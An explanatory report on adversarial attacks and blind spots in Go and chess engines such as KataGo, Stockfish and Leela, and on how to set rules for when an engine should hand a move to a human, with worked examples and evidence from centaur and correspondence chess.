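*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes training such an opponent for KataGo. The opponent learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first version won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, but a simple rule prevented this. The second version built a small group, let KataGo surround it, and then surrounded KataGo's ring of stones, according to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo had many chances to save the ring but missed them.

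The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo only slowly. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins come from exploiting this one weakness and not from general skill.

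KataGo's win probability gave little warning. It was typically above 99% for most of a lost game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. In some games it swung widely before collapsing, as in one example between moves 248 and 272. A rule that flagged unstable evaluations might have helped in those games, but Wang and colleagues don't say how often the swings came early enough to save the ring. No measurements of KataGo's predicted error in these games appear to have been published. The predicted error may well have stayed low, since the network learns it from self-play games, where such rings are rare.

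KataGo's extreme confidence may come from overcounting eyes. A group in Go is safe if it has two eyes, which are separate empty points that the opponent can't fill at the same time. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that the network passes partial eye counts along a group and, if the group forms a ring, counts the same eyes repeatedly. In training games, groups with two or more eyes are almost always safe whatever surrounds them, so overcounting would produce near certainty rather than a slightly high estimate.

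### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with circular groups to start 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary beat that network too, using a slightly different circular group.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tried two other repairs. In one, a KataGo network and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board mostly in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table includes one result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research:

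| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
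| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rates show that the repairs made attacks harder but didn't prevent them. They don't form a trend, because each program faced a different adversary. All of these attacks used variations on rings that a human would find about equally easy to handle.

Tseng and colleagues found another attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked less well against longer searches. More search therefore protects better against this mistake than against rings.

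Defending against a known attack is much easier than defending against a new one. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network with both convolutional and transformer layers resisted the original adversary better than a purely convolutional one. This result is encouraging, but KataGo's 2023 network also resisted the original adversary before losing to a retrained one.

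In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved because rings can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways for training examples to cover.

KataGo has improved since those tests. Its training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and the transformer networks followed that summer. AI Sensei reports fewer misreads in complicated fights but doesn't mention circular groups. There appears to be no published attack on any of the 2026 networks, so their resistance to a newly trained adversary is unknown. The failure of Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer suggests that switching to a transformer is not enough by itself to prevent such attacks.

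### Good moves that the search never tries

KataGo can also go wrong when no opponent is steering the game. In its three documented blind spots, the correct move had a prior of 0.11% or less. Engines assign a provisional value to unvisited moves, and the search tries such a move once its PUCT bonus, c × P × √N_total, where P is the prior, makes up for any shortfall in that value.

Suppose the shortfall is 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1, which is 5 percentage points of win probability, and c is fixed at 1.1. If we ignore the leading move's own small bonus, the first visit comes when √N_total reaches 0.1/(1.1 × P):

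| Prior | Playouts before the first visit |
|---|---|
| 0.11% | about 7,000 |
| 0.03% | about 92,000 |
| 0.008% | about 1.3 million |

The actual numbers depend on the position and on how KataGo adjusts c. If the first visit returns a value no better than the provisional one, the bonus halves, and the search doesn't visit the move again until the total number of playouts has quadrupled. For the move with a prior of 0.008%, that takes over 5 million playouts.

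A user who stops a search at 10,000 playouts might see that 9,900 of them went to one move, that the preferred move hasn't changed recently, and that the confidence bound is narrow. These figures describe only the moves that the search tried. KataGo's documentation gives no predicted errors for the three examples, so the examples don't show whether the predicted error would have risen.

Training can make a blind spot worse. According to KataGo's documentation, if the search consistently undervalues a tactical move, the training data favour other moves, and the network may lower that move's prior almost to zero. Later searches then try it even less. To counter this, KataGo adds random noise to the priors during training, which in effect raises about ten moves by around 2.5 percentage points each. That is usually enough for the search to visit a move within the first hundred or so playouts.

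Half of this noise goes mainly to moves whose priors are well above those of most legal moves. Even a prior of 0.008% was higher than that of almost any move picked at random, so the ranking of moves by prior contained some information that was not visible in the visit counts. A user could use this information by making KataGo search each of the 20 or 30 moves with the highest priors for a while, though KataGo's developers have not confirmed in controlled tests that favoring high-prior moves in this way helps even in training.

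A rare shape can mislead the evaluation as well as the priors. Wu gives the example of problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. More than a dozen stones look ready for capture, but capturing them at the wrong moment loses the fight. According to Wu, a program trained only on normal play is "basically hopeless" at this problem. After about half a week of training on this one position, KataGo began to find moves that Wu had not seen in earlier analyses.

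### Fortresses in chess

In a fortress, one side is far ahead in material but has no way to break through, so the correct result is a draw. This is hard for engines to detect because the extra material remains at the end of every line they search. The draw may become visible only when a line reaches the fifty-move limit, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Until then, a deeper search can return the same large advantage.

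*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a computer championship game in which Leela Chess Zero built a fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions from one point in the game and still gave a score of +7. For more than 100 moves, its score stayed above +3, which the paper equates to a winning chance of over 99%. Someone who judged the score's reliability by its steadiness would have trusted it throughout.

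Not every fortress has this effect. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes a drawn position in which White has only five pawns against Black's knight, two bishops and seven pawns. Black's knight and bishops are stuck behind their own pawns and can't move unless White frees them. According to the paper, this position seems easier for Stockfish than a related one, probably because there are fewer variations to calculate. A large material lead on a blocked board is therefore a reason to check the engine's score, but it doesn't prove the score wrong.

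One way to check a high score is to let the engine play both sides from the position. A winning advantage should eventually lead to captures, promotion or mate, whereas in a fortress the score stays high but the side ahead makes no progress. A draw could also mean that the engine missed a difficult win.

Stockfish 19's network learned from positions rescored with a Leela network, so it may recognise more fortresses than the version that played this game. That is a guess, and this example doesn't show how well the current engine does.

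### Plaskett's Puzzle

Plaskett's Puzzle is a chess composition in which White appears to be losing but can force checkmate. When James Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in 1987, only Mikhail Tal solved it. The solution takes 15 moves and includes promoting pawns to knights instead of queens. In *Chess AI* (2022), Maharaj, Polson and Turk gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and Leela Chess Zero.

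At depth 30, Stockfish's best score for White in the original version of the puzzle was −3.62, and the winning move was not among its top five. At depth 39, the winning move ranked first with an average score of +5.44. That version has a flaw that lets Black escape the mate, though White still wins. In a corrected version, Stockfish found the forced mate at about depth 40, after searching 1.9 billion positions, although the mate is only 29 plies deep. On the third move of the solution, White lets Black take a knight. Stockfish probably placed that move late in its list and searched it to a reduced depth. Maharaj and colleagues also requested five lines of play, which slows the search for the best one.

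Leela did not find the mate in the corrected version after searching 60 million positions. Its figures for three of White's moves were:

| Move | Prior | Share of visits | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight takes on e3 | 15.75% | 92.35% | 3.0% |
| Promote to a rook | 3.11% | 0.53% | 5.9% |
| Knight check on f6 (wins) | 7.40% | 0.36% | 4.9% |

This differs from KataGo's blind spots because the winning move's prior was not especially low. Leela searched about 216,000 positions after that move without finding the mate. When Maharaj and colleagues played the move on the board, Leela found the mate after about 5.5 million positions. If the original search had spent a tenth of its visits on the move, it would probably have found the mate.

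Repeating the search did not reveal the error, since the standard deviation of each move's estimated chance of winning was less than 0.1 percentage points across five runs. But the most-visited move had the lowest estimated chance of winning of the six moves in the results, and Baier and Winands's rule would have extended the search because of that mismatch. The mismatch did not identify the right move, however, because the highest estimate belonged to the promotion to a rook, which was also wrong. A person who saw every move below 6% might have concluded that White was lost.

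These results are from tests of engines from around 2021. The depths and visit counts don't apply to Stockfish 19 or current Leela networks, which may solve the puzzle much faster.

### Disagreement between engines

A second engine helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Stockfish and Leela differ in search and evaluation, and their strengths complement each other in some positions. Besides the fortress, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a game that Leela won after reaching a strong position. Stockfish's evaluation didn't turn negative until several moves later, even with searches of hundreds of millions of positions. A large difference between the engines' evaluations would have been a good reason to examine the position more closely.

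On Plaskett's Puzzle, a difference between the engines' evaluations would have come too late to be a useful warning. Stockfish at depth 30 and Leela after 60 million positions both evaluated White as losing. Their evaluations differed only once Stockfish had found the win, and by then Stockfish's output alone was enough to reveal the mistake.

Checking a Go position with a second engine may not reveal the error. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against Elf. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without computer help, beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each engine used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have used the method against Elf, Sai and FineArt. The vision transformer also lost some games to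 the original adversary, so a different network design may share the weakness if the training method is the same.

The adversary network's forecasts in these games were less extreme than KataGo's and changed more slowly. This suggests that a network with different training experience provides a more useful second opinion than another engine trained in the usual way.

An engine's evaluations can also contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares evaluations that should match, such as those of a position and its mirror image, or those before and after a forced move. Leela failed some of these checks. A large mismatch means that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, even if the correct evaluation is unknown. But an engine can pass the checks and still be wrong, since it may misjudge a fortress and its mirror image in the same way.

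People noticed the chess examples because an engine failed. The examples don't show how often two engines disagree when the preferred move is fine, or how many mistakes the engines share. Someone would have to measure both before using disagreement in a rule.

### What a confidence threshold would miss

An engine's confidence is still informative in many ordinary positions. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most opening lines considered draws stayed stable after more analysis, while some other evaluations changed a lot. Many of the evaluations that changed had been close to a draw, so flagging close evaluations would have caught them.

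Such a rule can't catch errors that look like ordinary confident decisions. Suppose an engine makes 100 serious mistakes in 100,000 moves, 80 of them in 5,000 positions with some warning sign and 20 in the 95,000 positions without one. Handing over the 5,000 positions catches 80% of the mistakes. To catch even half of the remaining 20, the rule would have to hand over about 47,500 more positions, because the engine's output doesn't distinguish the mistakes from the sound moves. Against an opponent who aims for the engine's weak spots, most mistakes would come without a warning sign, and a rule that did well in testing would miss them.

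A much weaker human can be right about these positions. Amateurs beat the adversary that beats KataGo, and Wu says that people usually grasp circular groups after a few examples. But a program can't rely on the engine's confidence to decide when to consult a person. It could instead look for rings of stones on a Go board, or for a large material lead in chess that produces no progress. KataGo's *Extra Networks* notes that Go networks in general are weaker in positions with very large groups or capturing races, so a program could flag those too. These checks would also flag many positions that the engine handles correctly, and they would cover only weaknesses that someone has already found.

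## Setting a rule for handing the move to a human

A warning sign justifies consulting a person only if that person is likely to choose a better move than the engine. A rule for deferral, or handing the decision to a human, therefore requires estimates of both the engine's mistakes and the person's.

### The basic rule

A move's loss is how far it falls short of the best move, for example in percentage points of win probability. Let L_E be the average loss to expect from the engine's move in a position, L_H the average loss to expect from the human's move, and c the cost of asking, in the same units. Playing the engine's move costs L_E on average, and asking costs L_H + c, so the program should defer when

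L_E > L_H + c

Suppose the engine's move has a 4% chance of being a mistake that loses 30 points, and the human has a 20% chance of making a mistake that loses 5 points. The engine's expected loss, L_E, is then 1.2 points, and the human's, L_H, is 1.0. The program should ask if the penalty for asking is 0.1 points, even though the human is five times as likely to make a mistake, but not if the penalty is 0.3 points.

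The oldest version of the rule doesn't involve a human. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by Chow (not the backgammon player), gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections for a program that classifies things and may reject a case instead of answering. In the form given in Dalitz's *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, the program rejects a case when no answer reaches a probability of 1 − t. With t = 0.1, it answers only when an answer has a probability of at least 90%.

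In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) took the human's loss into account and called the result learning to defer. They proved that the reject option is the special case in which that loss is constant. One of their examples is a program that detects melanoma but is unreliable on a form without pigment. If doctors are even less reliable on that form, the program should decide those cases itself, despite its uncertainty.

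Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that if all mistakes are equally bad and asking the human carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely as the program to be right. They also train the program and its deferral rule together, so that the program can specialize in cases the human handles badly. Most users of Stockfish or KataGo can't retrain the engine, so the two-stage method in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) suits them better. It leaves the program unchanged and learns only which cases to hand over.

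### A worked example

Suppose an engine chooses correctly in 97% of 1,000 positions. In the 50 positions where its estimated risk of error is highest, it chooses correctly in only 70%. It therefore makes 15 of its 30 mistakes in those 50 positions. Handing them to a human gives these results, before the cost of asking:

| Who decides the 50 positions | Mistakes in the 50 | Mistakes in the other 950 | Correct overall |
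|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 15 | 15 | 97.0% |
| Human who is right in 60% | 20 | 15 | 96.5% |
| Human who is right in 80% | 10 | 15 | 97.5% |
| Human who is always right | 0 | 15 | 98.5% |

The engine's output is the same in every row, so the rule for when to ask can't depend on its uncertainty alone. The human who is right in 80% of the positions prevents five mistakes in 50 requests, so asking this person is worthwhile only if one mistake does more harm than ten requests.

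Even the weaker human can help if the program can identify the positions where that human is more likely than the engine to be right. Suppose this human is right in 18 of 20 positions of one kind and 12 of 30 of another, while the engine is right in 70% of each. Handing over only the first 20 results in four fewer mistakes and raises the total accuracy to 97.4%.

The human's accuracy has to be measured on the positions that the rule would hand over. A player who is right in 90% of all positions may be right in a much smaller share of these, since strong players tend to misjudge the positions in which an engine changes its move late. The rule also depends on the engine's strength. Early human-engine teams could leave tactics to the engine and planning to the person, but *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) notes that the basis for this division changed as engines became much stronger.

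### Estimating the human's mistakes

The most direct method is to test the person on the risky positions. Suppose the engine is right in 70% of them and the person gets 80 out of 100 right. The standard error of the person's score is 4 percentage points, so the person is probably better in these positions. Without such a test, a program can use a model that predicts human moves.

The best-known models of human chess play are the Maia networks. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) described the first version, which had a separate network for each rating band and used no search, because search made it worse at predicting human moves. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced these with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves exactly. No model could reach 100%, because players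 with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. For estimating L_H, giving each mistake the right probability matters more than predicting the exact move.

KataGo has had a similar model since July 2024. It imitates Go players from 20 kyu, a beginner's rank, to 9 dan, and professionals from different years. The documentation suggests averaging the score after each move, weighted by the probability that a human would play it. Suppose the best move has a probability of 50% and leaves the player 5 points ahead, a second has 30% and leaves the player 3 points ahead, and a third has 20% and leaves the player 5 points behind. The average is a lead of 2.4 points, so L_H is 2.6 points. KataGo's usual search may barely visit the moves humans are likely to play, so the documentation recommends using about half the playouts on them and choosing a setting that keeps those playouts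 from affecting the evaluation.

If the search that chose the engine's move also supplies these values, it will normally rate that move best. L_E is then zero, L_H is zero or more, and the program never hands the move to the human. The deferral rule therefore needs values from a better source, such as a tablebase or a much longer search. Getting them is usually too slow during a game, but a developer can compute them for past positions, record the losses of both the engine's moves and the human's, and fit models that predict each loss from information available to the program when it has to decide.

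### What models of human play leave out

Most of these models ignore the clock. Maia-3 learned from online blitz games, and its developers discarded moves made after either player had dropped below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two networks of the Maia-3 design, only one of which received the players' remaining time. They compared the networks' blunder rates with those of humans who had less than 5% of their starting time left:

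| Player | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| Humans | 11.6% |
| Network with the clock | 11.4% |
| Network without the clock | 9.5% |
| Network with the clock, given false inputs showing ample time | 9.0% |

The last row uses the same positions as the others, so the difference between the network's two rates comes from the clock inputs, not from harder positions. A deferral rule that used the network without the clock would overrate humans in time trouble. It would also underrate them when they had plenty of time, because that network's moves were then slightly worse than the human ones.

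A model for a given rating also describes an average player. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to one person from a limited number of games, which could show, for example, that a club player is unusually good at rook endgames. Neither kind of model accounts for how people play after a program interrupts them to say that a position is critical. They may look harder than they did in the games the model learned from.

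*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap inside Maia-2. The researchers selected positions in which the network blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. At every rating, simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts in the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network's weak moves therefore don't show that it lacks the relevant knowledge, and they are poor evidence of what a real player at that rating knows or could find when asked.

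KataGo's human model matches players best without search, since even a few visits can let it solve tactics that weaker players would miss. But without search, it may be weaker than the strongest players. Its win rates can also be wrong after a big swing, partly because some people resign or start playing badly then.

### Which uncertainty to use, and how to weigh a mistake

The rule should be based on the expected loss from the engine's move, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its size. If the engine has a 50% chance of choosing the worse of two nearly equal moves, and the worse one loses only 0.4 points, the expected loss is 0.2. In another position, a 3% chance of an error that loses 40 points gives an expected loss of 1.2. A rule based only on the chance of error would hand the first position to a human before the second, even though its expected loss is smaller. A simple correction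 is to count only large mistakes, as Jiao and colleagues do when they define a blunder as a move that gives up more than 10 points of win probability, but this ignores a 9-point mistake entirely.

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) showed that choosing which cases a program should decline requires only ranking them correctly by expected loss. The paper gives two ways to learn such a ranking for any existing program, one of which trains a model to predict the program's loss. But a rule that compares the engine's expected loss with a human's also needs estimates of the right size. If the engine's estimated losses are all twice as large as they should be, the ranking stays the same, but the engine will hand the move to the human too often.

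*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a chess engine, the classes could be types of endgame. An attacked pawn made Stockfish more likely to err in one endgame and less likely in another, so a single threshold could easily suit one but not the other.

The loss also depends on who plays the rest of the game, because a winning move helps little if that player can't follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) describes chess programs built to leave positions that a weaker partner can take over.

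Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, found a similar effect in simulated teams. Maia and a Leela network of similar strength each proposed a move, and a "manager" chose between them when they disagreed. Against a weak setting of Stockfish, Maia alone scored 40%. With a much stronger Stockfish as manager, the team scored 50% at best, probably because that engine judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. A manager trained only on the results of the team's games reached 54% without seeing the proposed moves. A third manager, which could simulate how the game would continue, reached 80%. When the team members were less evenly matched, only this third manager improved on the stronger member's score, so there were useful choices that the other managers missed.

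### Where to set the threshold

Franc and colleagues compare three ways to set a threshold for a reject option:

- **By cost.** The program asks when the expected loss exceeds the cost of asking.
- **By target error rate.** The program keeps as many decisions as it can while its error rate on them stays below a limit. In the worked example, the engine errs in 1.6% of the 950 positions it keeps, so a limit of 1% would require more requests.
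- **By share of decisions.** The program keeps a fixed share, such as 95%, and hands over the riskiest 5%.

All three lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks positions by risk and hands over those above a cut-off. *PACT* (2026), a method for robots that ask people for help, sets the cut-off by dividing the burden of asking by the harm of an error. If a serious mistake is 20 times as bad as a request, the cut-off is 5%. This works if the human never errs. If the human can err, the engine should hand over the move when its chance of a mistake exceeds the human's by more than 5 percentage points.

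In practice, the human's time often limits how many decisions can be handed over. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases to review, L the time each takes and C the time available. Suppose a coach checks an engine's analysis of 100 games, with 40 decisions in each. Handing over 5% means 200 requests, or ten hours at three minutes each. If the coach has four hours, the limit is 80 requests, or 2%. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) proved that the cases to choose under such a limit are those where human input is expected to reduce the loss most. These may not be the positions where the engine is least certain.

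The penalty for asking can also change from one request to the next. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), it depends on how busy the experts already are. In a timed game, a one-minute consultation matters little with an hour left but may lose the game with 90 seconds left.

Human accuracy changes too. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. Their method uses recent results to update its estimate of the expert. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that every request adds to fatigue, and set upper and lower limits on the number of requests. One of their simulated experts starts at 80% accuracy, warms up to 95% and then declines towards 50%. In the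 worked example, this expert would improve on the engine at first but make the team worse once their accuracy fell below 70%.

### Whether to search longer first

Computing time for a longer search is often easier to spare than a person's attention. Suppose a search ten times as long corrects 9 of the engine's 15 mistakes in the 50 risky positions. The engine is then right in 88% of them, so handing them to the human, who is right in 80%, would make the team's results worse.

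*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes deferral over a series of steps as a stopping problem, in which waiting may show whether help is necessary but risks an action that nobody can undo. In chess or Go, nothing irreversible happens until someone plays a move, so waiting mainly uses up time on the clock. A program can therefore search first and ask a human only if the expected loss remains high. A learned stopping rule can help by predicting whether more search would change the move. If it probably would, the program should keep searching. It is better to ask when the search has settled on a move but there is another reason for doubt, such as a large material lead that produces no progress.

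### What to show the human

If a program shows its preferred move first, the person may simply agree with it. It seems safer to show the position, ask for a move, and then reveal the engine's choice. This also records the human's own accuracy, which the rule needs. Explanations improve decisions in some studies and lead people to trust wrong advice in others, according to the research reviewed in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024). Long engine lines may not help much, since *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that they are often beyond what most players can carry out.

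The program doesn't have to play the human's move. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats an expert's answer as information that the program can correct. Pugnana and colleagues show how much this can matter in an invented task with four possible answers. The program has one fact and the human has another, and each fact rules out two answers. The program and the human are each right half the time on their own, and no rule for choosing between them does better, but combining their facts always gives the right answer.

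A person's suggestion can help an engine in the same way. KataGo has an option that restricts the search to chosen moves, so a program could make it examine a move it would otherwise skip. If the evaluation rises, the human has found something the search missed. If it stays low, the human may be wrong, or the engine may be misevaluating the resulting position. The human's record in similar positions is then the best guide to which judgment to trust.

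### Signs that the rule is failing

The signs that a rule hands too many moves to a human are a rising number of requests, less time spent on each, and fewer mistakes prevented per request. *Flow-by-Flow* warns that hurried reviewers become more lenient and less reliable. The cause may be a software update, since a rule based on a fixed score can start flagging different positions when Stockfish's developers refit the curve that scales its scores.

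*Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) points out that frequent agreement can mean either that people are using good advice or following bad advice. To tell these apart, a developer has to count agreement separately for right and wrong moves. Suppose a human accepts 33 of the engine's 35 correct moves in the risky positions and 14 of its 15 mistakes. That person can correct at most one mistake and may introduce two. Adding some tablebase positions where the engine's proposed move is known to be wrong would show early on that someone is accepting the engine's mistakes.

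**Some mistakes never trigger a request.** To find them, someone has to check a random sample of the positions where the system didn't ask for help. In the worked example, there are 950 such positions, and 15 of them contain mistakes. A sample of 100 would miss all 15 about one time in five, so several hundred would be better. The sample can help estimate the overall rate of missed errors, but it will rarely include a blind spot that only a determined opponent would reach.

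### Engine outputs that could feed the rule today

Several current outputs could supply part of the rule, but each needs some work first:

| Output | What it could supply | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's scores for several moves | The size of a possible mistake | Conversion to expected results for the players concerned, and a separate estimate of the chance of error |
| Leela Chess Zero's visits and average values | Signs that the choice of move is doubtful | A model fitted to known mistakes, for example from tablebases |
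| KataGo's predicted error (rawStWrError) | A warning before the search begins | A test of whether it predicts wrong moves after the search |
| KataGo's lower confidence bounds | A comparison of the leading moves | Removal of moves with few visits, and an allowance for correlated errors |
| KataGo's score deviation (scoreStdev) | A rough ranking of positions by how open the result is | Correction of its upward bias, and evidence that it is related to mistakes |
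| KataGo's human move probabilities | An estimate of L_H | A comparison with the actual person's moves |
| Chessify's Confidence reading | A ranking of positions by how settled the search looks | Figures on how often evaluations at each level prove wrong |
| Backgammon rollout results and their JSD | Both the chance and the size of a mistake | An allowance for the program's systematic errors |

Backgammon comes closest to having a usable L_E. In one of the close decisions above, the expected loss was far too small to justify asking a human. For chess and Go programs, someone would first have to run the missing calibration experiment and also record the size of each mistake.

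A developer could then test the rule for a few hundred games without handing over any moves. The program would record each position where the rule called for a human, and the human would choose a move there without seeing the engine's. The developer would later score both moves with a longer search or a tablebase. This would measure L_E and L_H in the positions where the rule applies, before the rule is used in play.

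## Whether human and engine together beat the engine alone

Chess players began testing whether people can improve on engines long before anyone proposed a formal rule for deferral. The results are easy to misread because a team can do better than the human alone but worse than the engine alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* calls an improvement over the human alone "augmentation" and uses "synergy" only for teams that beat both members. Suppose a player scores 5% against some opponent, an engine scores 50%, and the two together score 45%. The engine has helped the player greatly, but it would have done better alone. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis which found that human-AI teams often do worse than the better member working alone, particularly on decision tasks.

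There could be three reasons for an engine to hand a move over to a human. The human may know a better move, may need a position they can handle because they have to play the rest of the game, or may be the one entitled to decide. Tournament results are almost entirely evidence about whether humans know better moves, while the recent experiments with human players are evidence about the other two reasons.

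### Freestyle chess

Between 2005 and 2008, players could enter eight online "freestyle" tournaments as a human, a program or a team of both, known as a centaur. During the first event, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, had used three computers to beat teams of grandmasters and win the event. The Hydra machines, which had special chess hardware with 16 and 32 processors, had already gone out in the main section, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

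*Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, who concluded in 2010 that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. One tournament can't establish that much. Nobody entered the same three computers without the two amateurs, so the result doesn't separate the amateurs' judgment from their hardware, their choice of programs or luck.

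The results of later events were less clear. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in the main section of the sixth event, which had 112 participants. Shoresh and Loewenstein, however, write that centaurs consistently took first place in these tournaments.

People did make a difference in these competitions, though not mainly through their skill at chess. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. Some people did persistently better than others with engines, but this ability was unrelated or even negatively related to their ability to play chess unaided. In the engine tournaments, people chose and tuned the programs, which then played alone. Much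 of the human contribution could therefore have come before the game started, rather than from advice on particular moves.

According to Shoresh and Loewenstein, the engines of 2005 were already stronger than any human, so a human could help only in positions where the engine made a mistake and the human noticed. Engines have since improved far more than people have, so such positions are probably much rarer now, apart from those that involve known weaknesses such as fortresses.

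### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and their international federation, the ICCF, allows them to use engines. Every entrant can therefore play as a centaur, and results date from long before engines were useful.

Hans Berliner won the world correspondence championship of 1965–68 with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the championship that ended in 2022 with two more wins than losses, and *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) attributes one of his wins to a clerical error. In the next championship, which ended in 2025, ten players shared the title.

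Draws have become almost universal. In a 2015 open letter to the federation, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel complained that 80% to 90% of games were drawn (Nickel, in *Correspondence Chess*). In one 2017 event, all 56 games were drawn, as the pseudonymous Aloril points out in a proposal to change the rules. By November 2025, about 98% of games in many tournaments were drawn, according to Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025).

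With 98% of games drawn, a team that won every decisive game would still score only 51%, equivalent to a lead of about 7 Elo. So even if some players add something by working harder or understanding more, it rarely changes the result against another well-equipped team.

The draw rate does not show that humans add nothing, because both sides have a human. If each human prevented the same number of losses, the games would still be drawn. To measure the human contribution, someone would have to enter engines playing alone and compare their results with the teams'. Humans may also improve many moves without winning more games, because the starting position is probably a draw and the opponent's engine can defend most slightly worse positions.

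Edwards gives examples of what a human could once add. In a game from before engines used neural networks, the engines favored a line that won a pawn but let the opponent set up a blockade and draw. Edwards found a different rook move, leading to an endgame that he had worked out was winning but that was beyond the engines' search horizon. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new move that he came up with himself and checked by computer. Edwards, a champion himself, picked these games to make a point, so they show that such contributions happened but not how often.

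In a less encouraging example, from the world championship final, Edwards spent 37 moves maneuvering behind a fixed pawn structure to make his opponent advance one pawn. He believed he could force the pawn to advance again, but not within the fifty-move limit. He tried another plan, but the game was still drawn. Edwards thinks this kind of slow maneuvering may be the main hope left for humans. When he reviewed his old games with neural-network engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

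The ICCF's server has since hosted a test of a scoring system that could reveal smaller differences between players. In a tournament that began in November 2025, a draw with extra material earns more points than a draw with equal material. The 78 games may separate the 13 entrants better than wins alone would, but they compare centaurs only with one another, not with an engine playing alone. The system also changes the aim of the game, since a player can score more by keeping an extra pawn that doesn't help to win.

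### A centaur made of two programs

In the simulated teams described earlier, Shoresh and Loewenstein used Maia, imitating players rated 1900, in place of a human, which let them test each team over 1,000 games. Maia's partner was a Leela network, and a manager settled their disagreements. Neither Maia nor Leela searched ahead.

The researchers trained one of the managers, a neural network, in rounds:

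1. The team plays games under the current manager and records every position where Maia and Leela disagree.
2. From each of these positions, the team plays the game out separately after Maia's move and after Leela's, with the current manager making the later choices.
3. A new network learns from the results to predict which partner to trust.
4. That network becomes the manager for the next round.

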